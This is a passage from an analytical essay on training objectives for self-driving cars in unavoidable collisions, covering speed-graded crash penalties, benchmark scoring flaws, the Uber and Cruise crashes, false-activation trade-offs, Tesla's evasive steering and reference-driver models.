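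This affects only scenes that begin when a crash is already unavoidable. If the scene starts two seconds earlier, some of the sampled trajectories will pass the van slowly enough to stop and will score above zero.

The score also treats fault crudely, because it doesn't depend on who broke a traffic rule. *iPad* gives the example of a stationary car, which isn't at fault if someone runs into it. This exemption makes sense because the replayed traffic that *MORE* (2026) describes in NAVSIM's first version can drive straight into a stopped car. But hitting a pedestrian who suddenly stepped out gets the same score as hitting one on a zebra crossing.

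If the wall were a concrete barrier standing on the drivable area, the softer rule for fixed objects could make hitting it the only option that scores above zero. GRPO would then strongly reinforce that choice, however small the score, even though the score doesn't measure injuries to passengers. The HUGSIM benchmark might remove this advantage because its score, described in *Latent-WAM* (2026), also counts collisions with buildings, fences and vegetation.

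A harmless escape can even score as badly as a crash. In NAVSIM's second version, according to *FPD-Drive* (2026), the wrong-way term halves the score after 2 metres of travel against traffic and reduces it to zero after 6. A car at 35 km/h covers 6 metres in about 0.6 seconds, so if it swerved into an empty oncoming lane to avoid the pedestrian, it could easily score the same as if it had hit her.

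Training on recorded crashes with this version could make things worse, because its filter removes the penalty for any failure that the human driver also committed. If the recorded driver hit the pedestrian, the filter would set the collision term to 1, as *PlanWAM* (2026) explains, and the policy would lose no points for hitting her. Progress and comfort would then largely decide the score, and both favour holding speed over braking hard. NAVSIM's recordings probably contain few such crashes, if any.

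*ReactDrive* (2026) still reports its results with NAVSIM's default weights. Those weights are reasonable for comparing planners in ordinary traffic, but they are a poor training signal for unavoidable collisions.

### Grading the penalty by speed

A penalty that rises with impact speed solves part of the problem. Abouelazm and colleagues describe one from a system called LeTS-Drive:

penalty = −x(v² + 0.5),

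where v is the car's speed at impact in metres per second and x is a number that engineers choose. The table applies it to the same four manoeuvres with x = 1.

| Manoeuvre | Penalty | Group-relative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed and hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h | −193 | −1.60 |
| Brake and hit the pedestrian at 24 km/h | −46 | +1.16 |
| Swerve left and hit the cyclist at 35 km/h | −96 | +0.22 |
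| Swerve right and hit the wall at 35 km/h | −96 | +0.22 |

Braking hard now reduces the penalty, even though the car can't avoid the crash. But squared speed is only a rough substitute for injury. In the injury formula that Porav and Newman used, slowing from 50 to 24 km/h cuts a pedestrian's risk of death by about 90%, while the penalty falls by only 76%.

But hitting the cyclist and hitting the wall now carry the same penalty, although passengers have seat belts and airbags and the cyclist has neither. To distinguish the two crashes, engineers have to choose how much weight to give harm to each person relative to the others. If hitting the pedestrian has a weight of 1, the penalty for braking is 46, and the penalty for hitting the wall is 96 times the wall's weight. Hitting the wall therefore has the lower penalty when its weight is below about 0.48.

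Published rewards come close to that number. One in Knox and colleagues' survey deducted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else. If engineers combined this ratio with the speed-graded penalty, the penalty would be 48 for hitting the wall and 46 for hitting the pedestrian. A slightly lower weight for fixed objects would send the car and its passengers into the wall instead. Nothing in the survey suggests that the designers chose the ratio with such a case in mind.

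Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a crash penalty that depends on severity and the type of road user. They add a continuous penalty for risky driving, because otherwise a near miss scores the same as a safe pass. They prefer impact speed to simulated damage as a measure of severity, because damage is extremely difficult to calculate for real crashes.

### The same prices in ordinary traffic

Very few journeys include an unavoidable collision, but the same penalties affect how a car drives on every street. Slowing from 50 to 44 km/h past 100 metres of parked vans adds about one second and, in the worked example, prevents the collision with the pedestrian. Whether a policy learns to slow down depends on how heavily training penalises that extra second compared with hitting her.

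Two of the rewards in Knox and colleagues' comparison scored parking above a crash. The stricter one, LeTS-Drive, deducted one point per second and used x = 1,000. A car that hit the pedestrian at 24 km/h would lose about 45,800 points, so slowing down would be worthwhile only if the chance of her stepping out at the critical moment were above about one in 46,000. On most streets the chance is probably much lower, so a policy trained with this reward would hold 50 km/h. LeTS-Drive was built for driving slowly through crowds, where people step out far more often, but it shows that even a penalty that looks very large can be too small.

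The gap a car leaves when passing a cyclist depends on the same calculation. Suppose the car could either wait ten seconds for a wider gap and lose ten points, or squeeze past at once. If the penalty for hitting the cyclist at 35 km/h is 95,800 points, squeezing past scores better on average whenever the chance of hitting him is below about one in 9,600. A fleet that took this risk with a hundred million cyclists would hit about ten thousand of them. If engineers made the penalty for hitting a cyclist half that for a pedestrian, the fleet could hit twice as many before waiting scored better.

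NAVSIM's score also lets progress offset crash risk. Ten percentage points of extra progress add about 0.04 to a trajectory's score, which roughly cancels a 4% chance of a crash in that scene. The score's time-to-collision term assumes that the car keeps its speed and direction, so a car could pass 20 centimetres from a cyclist riding parallel to it without lowering its score.

*FlowR2A* (2026) shows the effect of this exchange rate. Its network generates trajectories to match a requested NAVSIM score, so the researchers could make it drive more or less boldly. In the table, 100 is the best possible result in each column.

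| Requested score | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.9 | 75.9 | 87.1 |
| 0.95 | 98.6 | 85.1 | 90.3 |
| 1.00 | 98.0 | 88.4 | 89.6 |

Between the most cautious setting and the boldest, the points lost to collisions rose from 1.1 to 2.0, but the total score still went up. In another test, the researchers tripled the weight given to time to collision when the system chose among its trajectories. The points lost to collisions fell from 1.2 to 0.9, but the total dropped from 92.8 to 92.6 because the car made less progress. These differences are small and reported without margins of error. Even so, a researcher choosing by total score would have picked the less safe setting in the second test.

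Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, which would make the trade-offs explicit. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. By the same injury formula, the pedestrian's risk of death at 24 km/h is about 0.9%, so hitting her would cost about $104,000, not counting injuries she survives. If a passenger's time is worth $18 an hour, or half a cent a second, slowing down beside the vans is worthwhile when the chance of hitting her is above one in 21 million. That threshold is about 450 times stricter than the one in LeTS-Drive's reward. Using one value for every death also treats all lives equally, so pedestrians and passengers would differ only in how likely they are to be hurt.

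### How the five views would set the price

Defenders of learning from human drivers can say that recorded driving already shows how people weigh safety against time, for example in how fast they pass a parked van that might hide a pedestrian. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover this tradeoff by searching for reward weights that would make the recorded driving the best choice. But Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to check the result without already knowing the right reward. Drivers may also go too fast because they underestimate the danger, and the algorithm could mistake this for caring little about the pedestrian's safety.

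Those who favour scored outcomes have to choose a penalty for a crash. The most defensible way is to calculate it from an acceptable crash rate, instead of adjusting it until the car seems to drive well. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error.

Supporters of fixed limits would rather not give crashes a finite penalty that enough progress could offset. They prefer a ranked list of rules in which avoiding collisions comes first. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend such rulebooks because they don't need hand-chosen weights. But driving always carries some risk, so a car that put avoiding every risk of collision above progress would never move. Engineers would have to add a threshold for acceptable risk, which would serve much the same purpose as a finite penalty.

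Constrained training at least makes this threshold explicit. Engineers could set the limit at one crash per 800,000 kilometres, and the algorithm would raise the penalty until the policy met it. This is close to an automatic version of the gradual increase that Knox and colleagues propose.

On the expected-harm view, the penalty for a crash should match the harm from the injuries it causes. This restores the training signal when a collision is unavoidable, and it bases the difference in penalty between hurting a cyclist and hurting a belted passenger on crash data instead of a designer's guess. It doesn't determine how many seconds of delay should count as much as an injury, or whether the penalty should be smaller when a pedestrian is responsible for stepping out.

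These remaining choices matter most to those who want public judgement and law to decide. Governments already publish a value for preventing a death, and a regulator could set an acceptable crash rate in the same way. Existing surveys are less helpful. The Moral Machine asked people to choose who should die, but not how long they would wait behind a cyclist to make him safer. Germany's law on unavoidable harm doesn't specify how to weigh delay against safety either.

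### What would settle the question

Researchers could train the same policy several times, changing only the crash penalty, and measure crashes and travel times in a simulator it hadn't trained in. They should include a version in which the penalty rises gradually. If that version rarely crashed and still kept moving, there would be little reason to train with lenient penalties.

A second experiment could compare flat and speed-graded penalties in scenes where a crash is unavoidable. The main measure would be impact speed, but the researchers would also have to check ordinary scenes for needless hard braking.

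Companies could publish the crash rate at which their rewards break even, without revealing the full formula. Outsiders could then see whether a car's training requires it to be at least as safe as a human driver.

Experiments can show how many cyclists are injured and how many hours of delay result under each exchange rate, but they can't determine which rate to use, so someone still has to choose.

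## Can the outcome of an emergency manoeuvre be predicted well enough to reward it?

Grading a crash penalty by injury helps only if someone can estimate the injury. In the worked example, the car has 0.86 seconds before it reaches the pedestrian. To choose between braking and swerving by expected harm, it must estimate what is ahead, where everyone will move, how much grip the tyres have and how badly each person would be hurt, all within a fraction of that time. If the errors in these estimates are much larger than the differences in expected harm between the options, weighing the outcomes has little advantage over braking.

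A policy trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to make these estimates on the road, because the simulator calculated the harm during training. If the simulator also gives the policy imprecise positions and late detections, as real sensors would, training favours the actions that work best on average under that uncertainty.

A systematic error in the simulator is more serious, because the policy learns it. In the illustrative figures used earlier, braking and hitting the pedestrian causes a harm of 0.10, and hitting the cyclist causes 0.25, so swerving towards the cyclist has the lower expected harm if the chance of hitting him is below 40%. If cyclists get out of the way 70% of the time in the simulator but only 50% of the time in reality, the policy will learn to swerve when braking would do less harm.

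### Recognising what is in the road

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. Even at 100 km/h, a car 5.6 seconds from impact is 156 metres away and needs about 48 metres to brake to a stop.

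But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, each time the category changed, the software discarded her earlier path and treated her as if she had just appeared. Whenever it classified her as unknown, it assumed she was standing still. Estimating someone's speed takes at least two positions, so a system that keeps discarding the earlier ones has trouble detecting that she is crossing. The NTSB also found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

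Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, and then waited another second. Uber's engineers had added this delay, called "action suppression", to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. At 50 km/h, the car in the worked example could stop in time if it braked as soon as it detected the danger 1.2 seconds away. If it waited one second first, it would still be going about 44 km/h when it hit her.

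The delay was meant to avoid unnecessary braking. In the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by Streetsblog LA (2018), Uber said it had disabled emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but she had glanced away and braked only after the collision. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking because its radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. Engineers made these decisions, but a network could learn the same reluctance to brake from a reward that penalises hard braking too heavily.

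The car must also detect when its view is poor. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation into whether Tesla's software recognises reduced visibility from glare or dust and warns the driver. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. NHTSA has not established that the software is defective.

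### A pedestrian beneath the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash, concluded that the taxi could not have predicted it. According to Carrier Management (2024), the taxi detected the first collision and slowed slightly just before hitting her. Its left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

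It then made a worse mistake, moving forward about 6 metres at 12.4 km/h with the woman underneath, as CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports. The software had misread the frontal impact as a side collision. Most of her body was out of view of the lidar used to detect objects, and the software did not classify or track even her visible legs, according to Reuters.

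The software's objective at that moment was to get out of traffic. According to Cruise's recall notice for 950 vehicles, quoted by NHTSA, the cars could try to "pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary" when pulling over was the wrong response. Pulling over might have been sensible after a minor side impact.

Better penalties would not have corrected this. If the software has no record of a person under the car, it calculates a zero probability of hurting her, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. Exponent said that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have stopped to investigate. A rule to remain still after an unexplained impact would have had the same effect without any estimate of harm.

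Both cases became famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often such errors happen. The systems are also old by 2026 standards.

### Where the pedestrian will be a second later

Even if the software recognises the pedestrian at once, it still has to predict what she will do. In the worked example, swerving 1.8 metres into an empty lane clears her by about 0.65 metres if she freezes.

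If she keeps walking towards that lane at her normal pace, the car hits her at about 35 km/h, which is worse than if it had braked in a straight line. The swerve works only if she covers less than 0.65 metres, about half the distance she would cover at her normal pace. Whether swerving is better than braking therefore depends on whether the car's approach makes her stop.

As with the ladder in the road, a prediction network needs to treat the pedestrian freezing and the pedestrian walking on as separate possibilities. If half of all pedestrians freeze and half keep walking, the network can then estimate a 50% chance of a collision. But it can't predict which this pedestrian will do until she reacts, and by then the car has covered much of the distance it had left.

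In training, the reward for swerving depends on how the simulator models a pedestrian's reaction. Recordings can show what pedestrians did when a human driver braked, but they contain few swerves.

### How much grip is left

Cars rarely use more than about 3 m/s² of grip in everyday driving. At that level, a road that could supply 5 m/s² behaves much like one that could supply 8. The difference becomes obvious only when the car brakes or turns hard.

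On the road where the tyres can deliver only 5 m/s², braking reduces the speed at which the car hits the pedestrian to about 36 km/h, compared with 24 km/h at 8 m/s². The best possible swerve moves the car about 1.1 metres sideways, just too little to miss her even if she stands still. A planner that assumes 8 m/s² would choose a swerve that the tyres can't deliver, and the car would slide.

Learning can help with control near these limits. In the earlier tests on a slippery surface, Jiang and colleagues' policy steered a full-size car around a stationary obstacle. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether racing practice can teach a policy to avoid collisions on ordinary roads.

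A small network was trained with PPO in a physics simulator. It received 170 distance measurements across a 90-degree view and controlled the steering and throttle. On a racetrack with 15 other cars, one version learned to overtake, while another drove in the opposite direction and had to avoid oncoming cars. The reward was 5T², where T is the throttle setting from 0 to 1, so driving faster earned more. The policy lost two points whenever the steering jumped from one extreme to the other in a single step, because such jumps worked in the simulator but made the real car weave.

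The reward had no penalty for crashing, but a crash ended the drive, so the policy lost only the points it could still have earned. The researchers trained each version on up to 100 million samples, kept the best checkpoint, and transferred it to a one-tenth-scale car without further training. The small car drove towards a model intersection at 1 m/s while another car approached. The comparison system used model predictive control and treated obstacles as if they repelled the car.

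| Direction of the other car | Model predictive control | Trained to overtake | Trained against oncoming cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right | 7 of 10 avoided | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Head-on | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| From the left | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The side-on results differ by only one run. The head-on gap is larger, but if the comparison system and the policy trained against oncoming cars were equally good, a gap this large would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. The researchers attribute the comparison system's poor result to its computing time of 13.2 milliseconds, against 0.2 for the network. But at 1 m/s, the car moves little more than a centimetre in 13.2 milliseconds. The comparison system's simplified vehicle model and short planning horizon seem at least as likely to explain the result.

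The test also provides little evidence about tyres at their limit. If grip is the same, 1 m/s at one-tenth scale corresponds to about 11 km/h in a full-size car. The policy had no brake command and received no information about the type of obstacle ahead. The study is evidence that evasive steering learned in simulation can work on hardware, but the policy never had to judge which of two collisions would be worse.

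### How small an error changes the choice

Injury estimates are another source of error. In the worst version of the worked example, hitting the wall causes a harm of 0.06 to each of two passengers, or 0.12 in total. The expected harm to the cyclist is 0.25 if he can't get away, or 0.075 if the chance of hitting him is 30%. The table keeps these figures fixed and changes only the pedestrian's probability of serious injury when the car brakes and hits her at 24 km/h.

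| Pedestrian's injury probability | Lowest total risk if the cyclist can't get away | Lowest total risk if the chance of hitting him is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | brake | brake |
| 0.10 | brake | swerve towards the cyclist |
| 0.15 | hit the wall | swerve towards the cyclist |

The choice changes at 0.12 in the first version and at 0.075 in the second. If the risk of serious injury rises with speed about as steeply as the risk of death does in the formula Porav and Newman used, an extra 2.3 km/h at impact is enough to raise it from 0.10 to 0.12. The car would hit her that much faster if she were 60 centimetres closer than its sensors measured.

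Injury formulas are much less precise than that for any one person. They describe averages over many crashes, and engineers deliberately leave age out of the planner's calculations, although a collision that would only bruise a healthy adult may seriously injure a frail person.

A small estimation error can change which action the car chooses, but it adds little harm, because the options are almost equally bad near the point where the choice changes. Suppose braking has a 0.15 probability of injuring the pedestrian, but the car estimates 0.10 and brakes. Hitting the wall would have caused a total expected harm of 0.12, so the mistake adds 0.03. When only one estimate is wrong, choosing the action with the lowest estimated harm never adds more expected harm than the size of that error.

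This is the best reply to critics who want a car to ignore outcomes because estimates of them are uncertain. It works when the errors in injury estimates are modest, but not when the software has missed a person completely, as in San Francisco, or swerves to avoid something that isn't there.

### When most alarms are false

In the 100-Car study, drivers had a crash or near-crash roughly once every 2,400 miles. Suppose that once per mile a car encounters something that might be an emergency, such as a plastic bag, a strange shadow or a pedestrian standing close to the kerb. Suppose too that its detector recognises 99% of real emergencies and wrongly reacts to 1% of harmless scenes.

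Over 2,400 miles, this detector will react to about one real emergency and 24 harmless scenes. Only 4% of its activations will be justified, even though it is right about 99% of the scenes. In general,

P(real | activation) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)),

where b is the share of scenes that are real emergencies, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless scenes that trigger it.

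| Harmless scenes that trigger the detector | False activations per 2,400 miles | Activations that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 29% |
| 0.04% | about 1 | 51% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 80% |

A high share of false activations doesn't by itself make a system bad. Let B be the harm that a manoeuvre prevents when the danger is real, and C the harm it causes when there is none. The car should act when the probability of real danger is above

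C / (B + C).

Suppose either manoeuvre prevents a harm of 0.05 in a real emergency. If needless braking causes an average harm of 0.001, the car should brake whenever the probability that the emergency is real is above 2%. If a needless swerve causes an average harm of 0.02, the car should swerve only when that probability is above 29%. A detector whose activations are justified 4% of the time would therefore warrant braking but not swerving.

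Waiting for more evidence reduces false activations but leaves less distance for braking. If the car in the worked example waits an extra 0.1 seconds before braking, a tenth of Uber's one-second wait, it hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h instead of 24.

### People hurt by hard braking

Needless braking also injures people. According to workplace safety records covered by the news site TechCrunch in August 2026, Waymo and Zoox had reported more than 20 injuries to test drivers, including sprains, back pain and whiplash (Estrada, 2026, *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*). Many involved hard braking or sudden changes of direction.

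According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly caused by aggressive braking. After a car in Phoenix braked without explanation, its driver was off work for over 150 days. Cars also braked hard for no clear reason on at least two other occasions. Zoox drivers described repeated sudden braking, sometimes for debris that didn't exist.

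Some Zoox cars stopped because an internal fault shut down the driving software, so not all of these stops were false activations in the usual sense. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles driven. Waymo said safety was its main priority. Outsiders can't calculate a false activation rate from the injuries without knowing how many hard stops there were and how many were justified.

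Sudden braking can also injure people behind the vehicle. Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA was investigating Zoox after two of its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them. Both riders had minor injuries. In 2025, Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles (The Robot Report, *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles*, 2025).

### Steering for a human driver

Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion, introduced in September 2026, can turn on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) while a person is driving manually. Its purpose, according to the release notes reproduced by Tessie, is "to try to keep your vehicle safe and then continue driving". It can take over when the driver is inattentive or may have switched off the software by accident.

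Tesla's announcement also said that the software can steer around an obstacle when automatic emergency braking may not prevent an imminent collision, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) reports that Tesla allows this only on highways that aren't slippery, at speeds below 85 mph (137 km/h), and when the car detects no pedestrians or cyclists. The accelerator doesn't work during the manoeuvre, and light braking won't cancel it. The driver has to turn the wheel firmly to regain control.

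These conditions exclude many of the hardest predictions. The feature wouldn't swerve for the pedestrian in the worked example, because she is a pedestrian and the street isn't a highway. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tesla artık kazadan kaçmak için kontrolü devralabilecek* describes the exclusion differently, as applying to people on the escape path, which would allow a swerve when someone is standing elsewhere nearby. Both versions depend on detecting the person, which can fail, as it did when Cruise's software had no record of the woman under its car.

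Electrek noted at launch that Tesla hadn't explained how the software decides that steering is safer than braking, or whether drivers could turn the feature off. Teslarati reports that the feature works only when both Full Self-Driving and automatic emergency braking are enabled, so turning off either would presumably disable it. The release notes don't give the false activation rate, how likely danger must be before the car steers, or the rewards used to train the manoeuvre.

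Needless steering is a reasonable concern, since Electrek has documented an earlier release in the same software series swerving towards a ditch for no apparent reason. In July 2026, US regulators closed an investigation into needless braking by Tesla's cars after reports fell to a handful, according to Notebookcheck's *It may soon be impossible to crash in a Tesla*. That drop is encouraging, but a threshold good enough for braking may still be too low for steering.

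Few public results are available so far. On 28 September, an owner posted a video and said the software had taken over just as he was about to hit a kerb. According to Teslarati, this was probably the feature for inattentive drivers or accidental disengagement, so the video doesn't show whether the car can steer around an imminent frontal collision. A video of one successful intervention also can't show how often the feature steers when it shouldn't.

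### Should the car always brake in its lane?

Always braking in lane requires the fewest predictions. In the worked example, it lowers the impact speed whether the pedestrian freezes or keeps walking, and whether the grip is 5 or 8 m/s². If the car detects a danger that isn't there, braking usually only slows it down, but swerving can make it hit someone who would otherwise have been safe.

But at higher speeds, steering around an obstacle takes less distance than stopping. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, while the distance travelled while moving sideways rises only in proportion to speed, because that takes the same time at any speed. Moving a distance w sideways with acceleration a takes √(2w/a) seconds. The table compares stopping with moving 2 metres sideways, about enough to pass a stationary car, if the car uses all 8 m/s² of grip for one or the other.

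| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 2 metres sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 5.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 9.8 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 20 m |

Both columns leave out the delay before the car reacts, and a car that swerves also needs space to straighten up. Even so, at 100 km/h there is a range of distances at which a car can't stop before reaching an obstacle but could steer around it. In that range, a policy that always brakes would crash even if the next lane were empty. Tesla's decision to restrict evasive steering to highways fits this calculation.

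Stopping can also be dangerous. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in Mesa, Arizona, in which another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla. A very similar death occurred in Florida a few weeks earlier. Whatever made those cars stop, staying in a fast lane exposed the people inside to traffic from behind. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco, by contrast, should have stayed where it was.

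The evidence supports braking in lane by default and allowing the car to steer only when it is confident that the danger is real and the escape path is empty. Allowing it to steer into a path with people in it would require far better evidence, because the benefit would depend on predicting what those people will do and how badly each would be hurt.

### Testing predictions against what happens

Researchers could compare three policies on a test track: one that only brakes, one that also swerves into empty space, and one that compares the expected harm of every option. They would use full-size cars and soft dummies on moving platforms. Some dummies would stop when the car approached, while others would continue or turn back. The researchers would vary the track's grip without giving the software this information, and include harmless objects that might make the car brake or swerve unnecessarily.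 They would measure the speed and position of every impact.

The software should also record its predictions before it acts. Of the cases in which it predicts a 30% chance of hitting the cyclist dummy, about 30% should end in a collision. The software could pass this check by making vague predictions every time, so researchers would also need to check whether its choices caused less harm than braking alone.

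Dummies can't show how frightened people behave. Developers could test predictions of that behaviour by taking recordings of real near-crashes, hiding everything from one second before the closest approach onward, and comparing the software's predictions with what people did. This would test how well the software predicts pedestrians' movements when the driver brakes, but it couldn't show how they would have moved if the car had swerved.

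False swerves are easier to count. A company can run the software in the background while a person drives, and record each time it would have swerved. Human reviewers would then judge whether the danger was real. To show with 95% confidence that false swerves happen less than once per million miles, the company would need about three million miles without any. A large fleet could drive that far quickly, but the company would need to repeat the test after any update that changed the software's responses.

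Outsiders would also need access to the results. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that redactions in federal crash records limit what the public can learn. For each emergency, a useful record would include what the software detected, what it predicted for each available manoeuvre, which manoeuvre it chose and what happened. Investigators could then tell whether the software had mispredicted the outcome or had predicted it correctly and been trained to prefer it.

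## Does an unavoidable collision need an objective of its own?

A car that can only roughly predict where a swerve will lead is poorly equipped to choose between victims. Some philosophers and engineers therefore consider the trolley problem a distraction and want training to aim at noticing danger early and responding competently. Others reply that a trained policy will do something even when every option hurts somebody, and its training signal will have influenced what it does, whether or not the developers thought about it.

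### Four critics of the trolley problem

The best-known critics are often cited together, but they don't want the same thing.

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, argue that the trolley problem is a poor model for programming self-driving cars for crashes. In the trolley problem, one person decides alone and on the spot, whereas many people plan a car's response in advance. It also sets aside legal and moral responsibility and assumes that the outcomes are certain. But they accept that self-driving cars will crash and that somebody has to decide beforehand how the cars should respond.

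*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) proposes replacing trolley problems with the risk-management methods engineers use for other hazards, which is close to the expected-harm view. Under this approach, an unavoidable collision doesn't need a separate theory, because it is an extreme case of the same kind of risk as overtaking a cyclist.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, points to a tension in the puzzle, which requires the car to have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose whom it hits. The worked example shows that both can be true, because a car that can't stop within 12 metres can still steer, though with much less control over the result than the puzzle assumes. Himmelreich also thinks that disagreement about such cases calls for a political answer more than a moral one. He would rather study mundane situations, such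 as approaching a crossing with a poor view, because every car in a fleet handles them the same way many times a day.

De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues go furthest in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), arguing that such dilemmas should not inform engineering or policy at all because they are too rare, too hard for a car to detect and too hard to act on. Censi, a co-author, had led the work on rulebooks at nuTonomy.

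Simple arithmetic supports their point about detection. If one emergency in a thousand were a real dilemma, software that classified emergencies correctly 99% of the time would raise about ten false alarms for every real dilemma it recognised. If the car responded to a false alarm by choosing a victim, it might overlook a way to hurt nobody.

This is a convincing argument against a special mode for dilemmas. It is weaker against a graded crash penalty, because a policy trained with one does not have to detect dilemmas. The policy favours the actions that led to the least harm in simulation, and avoiding harm altogether scores best whenever it is possible.

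### Shifting risk without a dilemma

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2020) argues that a thought experiment can be useful even if the case never happens, because it can show which features matter morally. For example, if people agree that a car should accept a minor injury to its passenger to spare a pedestrian a serious one, engineers know something about how to weight those injuries when both are only possible. They would still need a principle for comparing a certain injury with a 30% chance of a worse one, which the simple case does not provide.

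Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who ran the surveys on whether people would buy a car that might sacrifice them, make a more practical argument in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019). The car between the lorry and the cyclist in the earlier example faces what they call a "statistical trolley dilemma". Over millions of journeys, its position in the lane determines how many cyclists and how many passengers are hurt, even though it doesn't choose a victim on any particular journey.

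They compare this to the bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a car that protects the car but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. Nobody fits one to hurt a particular person, and it is rarely possible to prove from a single crash that the bar made the outcome worse. But the effect is visible in the statistics, and regulators can act on it.

The figures below are invented, but they show how a fleet could face this choice without any car ever meeting a dilemma.

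| Serious injuries per billion kilometres | People in cars | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Fleet A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Fleet B | 15 | 25 | 40 |

Fleet B has the fewest injuries, but pedestrians and cyclists are worse off than with human drivers. Minimising total harm favours B, while anyone who thinks new technology shouldn't add to the danger for people outside cars would choose A. Better avoidance would shrink this difference but not remove it. If both fleets cut every kind of injury by a further 90%, B would still injure 1.5 more pedestrians and cyclists than A per billion kilometres.

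The statistical argument is hard to rebut. It shows that developers have to weigh one person's risk against another's in ordinary driving, but not that unavoidable collisions need an objective of their own, and Goodall and Himmelreich could accept it without changing their positions.

### A driver who is always paying attention

Developers who aim at competent avoidance need a standard for how competent the car must be. British law refers to a careful and competent human driver, and engineers have tried to build a reference driver, a computer model of how such a person would respond to a traffic conflict. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) defines "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as handling the car well in critical situations. If the model is too careful, a car that copies it will hardly get anywhere.

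Waymo's earlier model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that nobody drives this consistently.

NIEON doesn't use a fixed reaction time. The clock starts when events first depart from what a driver would expect, which *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) calls the onset of surprising evidence. The response time then depends on how quickly the conflict builds up:

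response time = c + k × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time measures how long the evidence takes to build, and c and k come from data on people who had their eyes on the road. With illustrative values of c = 0.4 seconds and k = 0.5, a conflict that builds up in 0.4 seconds gets a response after 0.6 seconds, and one that takes 2 seconds gets a response after 1.4.

Waymo uses the result as a pass mark. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company compares its system with NIEON on all collisions and on those that cause injury. Engineers can make the test stricter by lowering c, which is similar to choosing a faster percentile of human drivers.

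But NIEON starts with the same approach speed and position as the car under test, so the comparison measures only the response once a conflict has begun. If Waymo's car passes a row of parked vans too fast, NIEON does too. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises scenario tests more generally for concentrating on collision avoidance and neglecting overall driving quality.

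### From surprise to the brake pedal

Waymo's newer model is ReD ("Reference Driver"). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) describes the research behind it. Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo, which also funded part of the work at Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, while ReD also models what the person does.

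1. **Perception.** The model doesn't receive exact distances and speeds. It estimates them from how large the other vehicle appears and how fast that image grows. It can't detect growth below a certain threshold, so it may not immediately notice that a distant car has braked.
2. **Belief about others.** It imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favours paths that follow the rules, such as staying in lane. Once the other driver breaks a rule, it takes further violations more seriously.
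3. **Surprise.** At each moment, it measures how badly its current plan fits what it now expects to happen. These amounts add up, and it makes a completely new plan only when the total reaches a threshold.
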